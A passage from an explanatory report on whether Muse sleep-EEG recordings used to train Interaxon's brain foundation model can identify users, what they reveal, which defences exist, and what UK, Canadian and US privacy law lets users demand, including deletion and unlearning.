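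| Fuhrmeister and colleagues | Asleep, at home | 2 | 35 | Apparently not | 86% | 2.9% |
| Muhaimin and Nagarajan | Awake | 20 | 54 | Yes | 90.8% | 1.9% |

The sleep results show that a person's EEG can be distinctive even with fewer channels than a Muse has. Duarte and colleagues used one channel, measured between FPz, where the Muse has its reference electrode, and the top of the head. Their 63.9% is for single 30-second windows, and an attacker with a whole night's recording could combine hundreds of them. Both teams used the same public collection, Sleep-EDF, so their results are not fully independent.

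Testing on the same night also makes the task easier. The software may partly recognise how the electrodes sat that night, which would not help it on another night. *EEG-Based Personal Identification by Special Design Domain-Adaptive Autoencoder* calls this a common mistake that inflates accuracy.

The drop between sessions can be large. In *Balancing noise reduction and neural signature preservation in EEG biometrics*, accuracy fell from 97% within a session to an average of 33.6% across sessions, although it was 52% when people rested with their eyes closed. *EEG Subject Identification and Open-Set Rejection Across Paradigms* also found substantial drops in all five tasks it compared. Muhaimin and Nagarajan's high accuracy shows that such a drop is avoidable, at least with 20 channels of laboratory EEG.

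There is less evidence for four channels. *Leveraging Multiple Distinct EEG Training Sessions for Improvement of Spectral-Based Biometric Verification* describes a 2010 experiment on ten people, each with five sessions over two weeks. Accuracy was 81% with four channels and 71% with two, compared with 10% for guessing.

Some features of a person's sleep also persist from night to night. *Individual Differences in Frequency and Topography of Slow and Fast Sleep Spindles* found that the distribution of spindle activity over the scalp correlated at about 0.6 between two nights. Software could recognise people across nights more often than chance, though only about 20% of the time with the weakest measure. A Muse has too few electrodes to map the scalp this way.

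The most useful experiment would be to try to identify Muse sleepers on one night from their recordings on another night. None of these studies tried this, but Interaxon has suitable data, including the 539 nights from four sleepers in the 2024 age study. If the company did train its model to give similar outputs for recordings from the same person, those outputs could serve as the features in step 1. Avramidis and colleagues, who built the openly documented model BrainCodes, advise treating what such models extract from EEG as identifiable data.

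### From 17 people to 500,000

In these experiments, the right person is always on the list, and the list is short. A larger group gives the software more chances to find a stranger who happens to match better. If each stranger has the same small probability f of matching better, and these chances are independent, then:

accuracy = (1 − f)^(number of strangers)

Choi's software had to distinguish each person from 16 strangers, so its accuracy of 88.4% implies that any one stranger has about a 0.8% chance of matching better than the right person. Among 500,000 users, about 3,800 strangers would match better. Even Fan's 99.3% accuracy among 109 people implies about 30 better matches among 500,000.

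This formula exaggerates the decline in accuracy for one of Muhaimin and Nagarajan's identification programs. The program was 87.0% accurate with nine people and 66.1% accurate with all 54, but the formula predicts about 40% for the larger group. One likely reason is that some people are much easier to recognise than others, as Fuhrmeister and colleagues found.

Experiments with MRI scans show a similar decline over a much larger range of candidate numbers. According to Pernet and colleagues, researchers who removed the face from scans correctly matched them to photographs 9.6% of the time with 157 candidates, 0.8% with 6,500 and 0.03% with 865,000.

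A system that cannot identify one person among 500,000 can still narrow the search. If EEG reduced the candidates to 30 people, knowing the sleeper's age, sex and country might be enough to identify the sleeper. Someone who already suspects that a recording belongs to a particular person has an easier task, since they need only compare it with a known recording of that person. They would also have to allow for the possibility that the person is not in the database, which the closed-group experiments do not test.

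### How strongly this applies to Muse users

No one is known to have re-identified a Muse user from their brain recordings. Bedroom recordings are noisier than most laboratory ones, people put the headband on slightly differently each night, and EEG changes with stress and age. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) concludes that identifying people from EEG can become harder within days and remains difficult to do reliably over long periods.

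Noise gives only partial protection, because it can be distinctive too. Fuhrmeister and colleagues suggest that interference from a particular device or home may have made some people in their study easier to recognise. Such interference could link a person's recordings from many nights, until they replaced the headband or moved house.

The lack of known cases is reassuring, but it is limited evidence because Interaxon does not publish its recordings, so outsiders have had little chance to try to identify people from them. Not publishing the recordings also protects users for as long as the company keeps the data secure.

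Pernet and colleagues asked specialists to rate 34 types of brain data from 1 to 5. Raw EEG scored 2 for the likelihood of re-identification and 3 for the likelihood that software could tell one person's data from other people's. The paper classifies EEG as "distinctive", which ranks below "identifiable", a category it reserves for raw MRI and CT scans that can show a face.

This assessment is reasonable for EEG alone, but the specialists did not consider accompanying details such as ages and dates. They were also thinking of research data, not a company's archive linked to customer accounts. Many of them work in fields that would benefit from easier data sharing.

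### What a recording can reveal about a person

An attacker may want to learn something about a person whose identity they already know. Age is the best-tested example of what Muse recordings can reveal. Banville and colleagues estimated it from one night at home with a typical error of 7.6 years. This is close to the average error of 8.1 years that *Brain Age from the Electroencephalogram of Sleep* (Sun, Paixao and colleagues, 2018) reports for healthy people recorded in a laboratory. The two groups differed in age and health, so the figures are not directly comparable.

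One person's estimated age varies from night to night, with a standard deviation of 3.3 to 5.5 years among the four long-term sleepers. Averaging many nights gives a steadier estimate, though it can still be consistently too high or too low. Interaxon promotes brain-age estimates and states a typical error of about seven years.

Sun and colleagues found that people with neurological and psychiatric diseases tended to have brains that looked older than their actual age, as did people taking medication for diabetes or high blood pressure. These are differences between groups, and because the age estimates are typically off by eight years, an older-looking brain is only weak evidence that a particular person is ill.

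Tech Times UK cites research at Ben-Gurion University on personality traits and cognitive abilities, and a University of Southern California paper that discusses links between EEG and mental health, neurological conditions and substance use. Tech Times UK gives no accuracy figures and notes that the findings do not establish what Muse recordings reveal.

Even a fairly accurate model would be wrong about most of the people it flagged for a rare condition. Suppose 1 in 100 users has the condition, and a model flags 80% of them and 20% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, it would flag 80 people with the condition and 1,980 without it, so only about 4% of the flagged people would have it. A wrong guess could still harm someone if an insurer or employer acted on it.

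If a study lends headbands only to people with a particular diagnosis, anyone who learns that a person took part also learns that they have that diagnosis, without needing to analyse the EEG.

### Defences and what they cost

A company's easiest defence is to remove or blur the details around the recording, for example by deleting dates and replacing exact ages with ten-year bands. This should do little harm to training on unlabelled EEG, because the practice task does not need ages or dates. Deleting the codes that link one person's nights would do more harm if the model learns by comparing those nights.

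Protecting the brain signal itself is harder. Bradbury and Tech Times UK both cite a University of South-Eastern Norway paper, Sadiq and Toorani's *Differentially Private EEG Feature Anonymization* (2026), as evidence that removing names may not be enough. Sadiq and Toorani give this warning as the reason for their work, not as a result. They tested how much useful information survives after noise is added, and did not try to re-identify anyone.

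They took 122 clinical recordings from 17 patients, with about 33 channels, and reduced each patient's recordings to 363 features. They then added noise using differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect what a company or hospital releases:

P(result with one person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(same result with different data for that person) + δ

P means probability, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but requires more noise. Sadiq and Toorani tested epilepsy detection at ε = 10, which is a loose limit because e¹⁰ is about 22,000. Even so, the Gaussian method, which draws noise from a bell curve, added noise about 19 times as large as the features.

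Without added noise, the software correctly classified three of the five patients with epilepsy and nine of the 12 without it. The average of those two rates, known as balanced accuracy, was 0.675. With Gaussian noise it fell to 0.500, the same as guessing, because the software labelled everyone as having epilepsy. With Laplace noise it fell to 0.342, even though there was too little noise to provide the formal guarantee. The experiment shows that strong noise can destroy useful information, but 17 patients are too few to estimate how much a company like Interaxon would lose.

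A company can instead add noise to the weight updates during training, which limits each person's influence on the finished model. The noise makes the model less accurate, but this effect usually shrinks as more people contribute. The noise protects people against attacks on the model, but the original recordings remain as identifiable as before.

Other defences try to remove only the identifying part of the signal. Muhaimin and Nagarajan measured how the signals at different electrodes vary together, then adjusted each person's recordings so that these relationships had the same average and spread as the group's. Across five programs, the best accuracy at identifying which of 54 people a recording came from fell from 90.8% to 9.9%. Accuracy at telling which hand a person imagined moving fell from 65.1% to 63.0%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the defence removed about a seventh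 of the accuracy above chance. In a second dataset, task accuracy fell by 7 points.

This protection may also be weaker than it appears from the figures, because all five programs looked for the same general kind of pattern that the defence altered. Fuhrmeister and colleagues showed that a defence can work well against one attacker and much less well against another. They trained a network to rewrite sleep EEG so that sleep-staging software still worked but identification software failed. Identification fell from 86% to 3%, about the same as guessing, while sleep staging fell only from 78% to 76%. But when they trained new identification software on the rewritten recordings, as a real attacker could, it reached 65%.

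Duarte and colleagues found that the 30 features most useful for identifying people did not overlap with the 30 most useful for sleep staging, and that the two top-100 lists shared only 13% of their features. A company could therefore drop some of the most identifying features without losing those that matter most for staging.

Filtering out the patterns that identify a person is harder for a brain foundation model, because its developers want it to learn patterns for tasks they have not yet chosen. A filter designed for sleep staging might delete an early sign of disease along with the patterns that identify the sleeper.

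## What a user can demand after the fact

A user in England has a good claim to a copy of the brain recordings that Interaxon holds, and a reasonable claim to have the company stop training on them and delete them. Removing their effect on an existing model is much harder, and no law clearly entitles a single user to it. In the United States, a user's rights depend on the state and on some confusing definitions.

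### How UK law reaches a company in Toronto

The UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, applies to a foreign company that offers goods or services to people in the UK or monitors their behaviour there. Interaxon meets the first condition if it markets and ships headbands to UK customers, and it plausibly meets the second by recording users' sleep in the UK every night.

Enforcement against companies abroad is slow. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI £7.5 million in May 2022. Clearview argued that UK law did not apply to it, and the two sides were still in court in October 2025, when a tribunal sided with the ICO on that point. Interaxon would find that argument harder to make because it sells directly to consumers.

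The ICO's *Guidance for consumer Internet of Things products and services* (2025), updated in June 2026, applies the law to connected devices. The ICO's *About this guidance* includes sleep monitors in its list of products and explains that "must" marks a legal requirement and "should" marks good practice.

### Whether sleep EEG is health data

The UK GDPR gives extra protection to "special category" data. The list of these categories includes health data but does not mention neural data. If sleep EEG is health data, Interaxon needs a legal justification for using it in addition to the one it needs for any personal data.

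The ICO discussed the question in a 2023 report on neurotechnology, which it says is not formal guidance. The chapter *Regulatory issues* treats identifiable neural data as personal information in every case, but warns organisations not to assume that it is health data just because it comes from the body. Another chapter, *Defining neurodata and neurotechnology*, says the answer often depends more on why the data is used than on the device.

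The ICO's *Draft guidance for consumer Internet of Things products and services* (June 2025) gives examples closer to a sleep tracker. A step count alone is unlikely to be health data, since people take few steps for many reasons. A body mass index is more likely to be health data, because it may reveal something about the person's health. A "health score" that a company deliberately calculates also counts as health data.

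Muse's sleep report, with its score out of 100, resembles the last two examples and is probably health data. The recordings in the training set are harder to classify. Interaxon could argue that training on unlabelled EEG reveals nothing about any one person's health. But it promotes the model as a way to detect early cognitive decline and neurological problems, so the purpose looks medical. A regulator that focuses on purpose could reasonably side with the user.

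Brain recordings are also special category data when a company uses them to identify people. Interaxon may have trained the FBM to recognise which recordings come from the same person. If so, it probably did so to learn useful features of the signal rather than to identify anyone, so this rule probably does not apply.

The law may become clearer. In March 2026, the ICO commissioned a 20-person citizens' jury on neurotechnology. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Neurodata on the regulatory radar* (2026), the jurors were surprised that brain data does not automatically get special protection. They preferred opt-in to opt-out, and one suggested letting people give or refuse consent retroactively. Nesta, the charity that ran the jury, says the ICO will use the results to develop formal guidance. Ministers can now also add new types of data to the special category list. In the meantime,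 Lewis Silkin advises companies to treat neural data as if it were already on the list.

### What lawful basis AI training needs

A company must choose a lawful basis for using personal data before it starts, and tell people which one. This rule applies whether or not EEG counts as health data, so it gives users their most straightforward complaint. Interaxon's privacy policy did not mention AI training when the company trained the model.

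The ICO's *How do we ensure our IoT products process information lawfully?* lists the lawful bases most relevant to connected devices. Of these, contract, consent and legitimate interests could matter here.

Contract is a poor fit, because Interaxon can produce the sleep report a customer paid for without training on the recording.

Consent requires a specific, active choice, separate from the terms and conditions. The ICO says there is no such thing as "opt-out consent". A company also cannot make consent to an extra use of data a condition of a service that works without it. Wearing the headband after a policy change therefore does not count as consent. Even people who joined Muse's voluntary research programme may not have given specific enough consent.

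Legitimate interests is probably Interaxon's best option. The company would have to show that it had a legitimate purpose, that it needed the recordings for that purpose, and that users' interests did not outweigh it. Interaxon could point to better sleep features, possible medical benefits and the removal of names. But users could not have known from the policy to expect the training, and the company could have asked them through the app. The ICO thinks wellbeing products may find this test difficult because the data are so intimate and people find it hard to know what they are revealing.

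The ICO does not regard consent as inherently better than the other legal bases. It worries that people who hear a lot about consent will assume they can always withdraw it, even when a company relies on a different one.

If the recordings are health data, Interaxon also needs explicit consent or another condition for using special category data, such as scientific research. Under UK law, scientific research now expressly includes commercial research, but this condition also requires the work to be in the public interest. A model that detects dementia might qualify, but the public interest would be harder to show for a smart alarm clock.

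### When recordings count as anonymous

None of these duties apply to anonymous data. Under the ICO's draft guidance, a company deciding whether data is anonymous must consider every means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify someone, including information it would have to get from another source.

Removing names and email addresses does not meet this standard by itself. The training recordings are probably still personal data, at least while Interaxon can compare them with recordings from named accounts. Interaxon would have a stronger case that the recordings are anonymous if it had destroyed any linking codes, removed dates and ages, and tested whether it could match the recordings to its own customers.

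The ICO invited comments until 19 October on draft guidance for research, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO launches consultation on draft guidance regarding anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026).

### Access, objection and erasure

The right of access entitles a user to a copy of their personal information, normally within a month. The ICO says this includes raw neural data, even if it is difficult to interpret. A user such as Jinnah could therefore ask for the EEG as well as the sleep reports.

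A related right, data portability, lets people take their data to another service. According to the ICO's *How do we help people exercise their rights?*, it applies when a company relies on consent or a contract to process the data, and it covers information the person provided but not information the company created from it. The EEG probably qualifies, but the sleep score does not.

If Interaxon's lawful basis for the training is legitimate interests, a user can object, and the company must stop unless it has compelling reasons that override the user's. If the basis is consent, the user can withdraw consent instead. A user who does not know which basis applies can do both in one letter.

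A user can have the right to erasure if they successfully object, if they withdraw consent or if the company used their data unlawfully. The company can still refuse in some cases, such as when deletion would seriously impair scientific research. That would be a weak excuse for keeping one person's recordings, because even 1,600 hours of sleep is only about 0.01% of the 16.7 million hours that Interaxon has claimed.

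If a company cannot tell which user a copy without a name came from, it does not have to collect more information just to answer a request. But it must tell the user that it cannot identify their data, and let them supply details that would. A user could offer a list of bedtimes, or a new recording to compare with the old ones. They might have to help Interaxon re-identify a recording to get it deleted, and a match would undermine any claim that the recording was anonymous.

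### What Canadian law adds

Canada's federal private-sector privacy law, PIPEDA, applies to Interaxon because the company is in Ontario, which has no equivalent general law. A complainant does not have to be Canadian.

Consent is central to PIPEDA, and it is valid only if the company could reasonably expect people to understand the nature, purpose and consequences of what they were agreeing to. Sensitive information generally requires express consent. A policy that omitted AI training would probably not meet this standard. The exception for research applies only where asking for consent is impracticable and the company notifies the federal Privacy Commissioner first. Interaxon could have asked its active users for consent through the app.

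De-identified information still counts as personal under PIPEDA if there is a serious possibility that someone could use it to identify the person. Users can ask for access to their information and withdraw consent, subject to legal and contractual limits. PIPEDA has no general right to erasure like the UK's, although companies should destroy information they no longer need.

The main weakness is enforcement, because the Commissioner can investigate and recommend changes but cannot order them or impose fines. After the Commissioner reports, the complainant can ask the Federal Court for an order or damages. In the Clearview case, the binding orders came from provincial regulators in British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec, after the company rejected the joint findings of the federal and provincial investigators.

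### Users in the United States

Four states regulate neural data through their privacy laws (Mathews, 2025, *Neurotech Laws and Legislation Update*), and Vermont passed a separate law in 2026. The dates of these laws matter because Interaxon had trained the first version of the FBM by March 2025.

| State | Timing | Consent or opt-out? | Main difficulty for a Muse user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | In force from August 2024 | Consent | May cover neural data only when a company uses it for identification |
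| California | In force from January 2025 | Opt-out | No opt-out if the company does not infer anything about the person |
| Montana | In force from October 2025 | Express consent | May cover only companies that handle genetic data |
| Connecticut | In force from July 2026 | Consent | Took effect after the first FBM |
| Vermont | Signed in 2026 | Neither | No way to enforce it |

The consent requirements in Montana's law best fit this dispute. The law requires separate express consent for any use of neural data beyond the primary purpose, and AI training is arguably such a use. It also requires consent to store the data outside the United States, which would matter if Interaxon keeps its recordings in Canada. But the law defines the companies it covers in terms of genetic testing and genetic data. Mathews notes that the legislative history suggests lawmakers intended it to apply more widely,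 so a court might still apply it to a headband maker.

Colorado's law has a similar problem. Its definition covers biological data that a company uses, or intends to use, for identification, and most commentators think it leaves out other neural data. If the FBM's training involved telling people apart, a regulator could try to argue that the definition covers the data used, though learning general features is not the same as identifying someone.

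Connecticut's law clearly covers EEG because it protects measurements of the central nervous system. Privacy notices there must also disclose whether a company uses personal data to train large language models. This requirement probably does not apply to the FBM, which learns from brain signals instead of text.

People in California can limit some uses of their neural data, but a company does not have to ask them first. The right applies only if the company uses the data to infer characteristics about them. Interaxon could argue that it does not infer anything about any individual when it uses recordings to train AI.

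Colorado, California and Connecticut all exclude properly de-identified data from their privacy laws, and Interaxon's main defence is likely to be that the recordings qualify. For data to qualify, a company generally has to take reasonable steps, beyond deleting names, to prevent anyone from linking it to a person, commit publicly not to re-identify it and hold recipients to the same promise.

The Vermont law recognises a right to "mental and neural data privacy". But it does not explain how people can exercise their rights and has no enforcement mechanism, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026).

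Washington state residents may have a better option in the My Health My Data Act, a general health data law. It requires companies to get consent before using consumer health data for anything beyond the service the person requested, and it lets individuals sue. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the act applies to devices like the Muse headband.

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and its medical privacy law, HIPAA, does not cover a company that sells a headband directly to consumers. Users must therefore rely mainly on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Federal law on such practices does not require a company to get consent, offer an opt-out, publish a privacy policy or delete data on request. Antonopoulos points out in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC also has to decide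 case by case whether a practice is unfair or deceptive.

In 2025, Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey asked the FTC to investigate neurotechnology companies and make them report how they use and share neural data, according to ZME Science. They also asked it to apply children's privacy rules to the companies' products and begin writing standards for consent, storage and use, and they called for limits on secondary uses, including AI training.

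The same senators then introduced the MIND Act, which would give the FTC $10 million and a year to study the gaps in the law. The bill would not itself give Muse users a right to consent or opt out. By spring 2026 it had not advanced, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine did not expect it to advance in an election year.

Bradbury's account of the Science report mentions no lawsuit or regulatory action over Muse. This is only weak evidence that there has been none, because the account appeared within days of the report and regulators often investigate without announcing it.

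### Why deleting a recording does not change the model

A recording's effect on the model's weights is hard to undo because later changes build on it. A toy model with a single weight, w, shows the problem. Suppose w starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards the value of each recording, x:

new w = w + 0.1 × (x − w)

Anna's recording has a value of 10 and Ben's has a value of 2. Training on Anna's recording moves a model weight, w, from 0 to 1, and training on Ben's then moves it to 1.1. If the company deletes Anna's recording, w is still 1.1.

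The company could subtract the 1 that Anna's recording added, leaving 0.1. But a model trained only on Ben's recording would have a weight of 0.2. The subtraction gives the wrong answer because the change from Ben's recording depended on the weight's value, which Anna's recording had already changed. A real model has millions of weights, and training usually goes through the same recordings many times.

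The ICO has no general solution either. According to Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, it accepts that removing someone's details from a model already trained on them remains an open problem. In October 2026, the ICO announced that ten large AI developers, not including Interaxon, had changed their data practices or promised to (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

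### Ways to remove a user's influence

The surest way to remove the influence of a person's recordings on a model is to delete them and retrain the model from scratch. Little data would be lost. A user with 1,600 hours in the reported 50,000-hour training set would account for 3.2% of it, and one with the average 33 hours for less than 0.1%. The expense comes from repeating the training, adapting the new model to each feature and testing it again.

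The cost of retraining the FBM is hard to estimate because Interaxon has not published its size. If the model is about as small as BrainCodes, an openly documented model with 1.9 million weights, retraining should be affordable. The company could also collect deletion requests and leave all of those recordings out of the next version, as long as it then retired the old one.

Some developers prepare for deletion by dividing the data into groups, training a separate model on each and combining the models' predictions. With 20 equal groups, removing one person's data means retraining only one model, which takes about a twentieth of the computation. But each model learns from less data, which can make the combined system less accurate. The developer also has to set this up before training, so it would not help with an existing FBM that was trained without it.

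Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished weights to estimate what they would have been without a recording. One version uses this formula:

new weights ≈ old weights + (1/n) × H⁻¹ × g

Here n is the number of recordings, and g lists how fast the error on the deleted recording changes with each weight. H is a table with an entry for every pair of weights, showing how the slope of the average error for one weight changes as the other changes. For a model with 1.9 million weights, H would have about 3.6 trillion entries, so engineers have to use rougher estimates. The formula is also most reliable for models much simpler than transformers.

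A cruder method trains the model to do worse on the deleted recording while keeping its performance on the others. This takes less computation than full retraining, but it can damage the model or leave traces of the recording behind. It is also difficult to check, because the best comparison is with a model retrained without the recording, and that requires the retraining the company was trying to avoid.

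A regulator can go further and require a company to destroy the model. The FTC did this in its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about when it applied facial recognition to their photos and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The company had to delete those photos and any facial recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos.

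Everalbum and Interaxon both trained AI on material that customers had supplied for another purpose, but the FTC accused Everalbum of making false statements, while the complaint about Interaxon is mainly that it left something out. A serious omission can still be deceptive under US law, but the FTC would have to prove that the omission was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them.

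If the FBM were destroyed, users could also lose AI Coach and the other features that depend on it until Interaxon built a replacement. Ordering Interaxon to retrain the model using only recordings from people who had agreed, and to withdraw the old model by a deadline, would address the same problem with less disruption to users.

### What a user can do now

For a user in England, the order matters because anyone who has their recordings deleted first cannot get a copy afterwards.

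1. **Keep some evidence.** Save the current privacy policy, screenshots of a few sleep reports and the dates and times of those nights. These could help Interaxon find recordings without a name.
2. **Ask for access.** Request the raw EEG and ask which lawful basis the company used, who received the data, how long it will keep them and whether it used them for training. The reply should provide a copy and reveal which of the other rights apply.
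3. **Object to training and withdraw any consent.** If this succeeds, it keeps the recordings out of future models. It does not change the current one.
4. **Ask for erasure.** Name the account, backups, research copies and training copies, and ask Interaxon to pass the request on to anyone it shared them with. The ICO warns that deleting an app does not necessarily delete the data.
5. **Complain if the answer is inadequate.** Since June 2026, companies under UK law have had to acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days. The next step is the ICO, and a user can also complain to Canada's Privacy Commissioner. A complaint is unlikely to get one person's influence removed from the FBM, but several could lead to an investigation of the training as a whole.
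6. **Stop sending new recordings.** A user can stop wearing the headband or record with software that bypasses Interaxon's servers. This protects future nights only.

Americans can send similar requests. Colorado, California, Connecticut and Montana give people the right to access and delete their neural data where those states' laws apply. People in other states can still ask Interaxon about deleting their data and opting out, as Bradbury recommends, though the company may have no legal duty to agree. They can also report the company to the FTC, which uses complaints to decide what to investigate but does not resolve individual cases.
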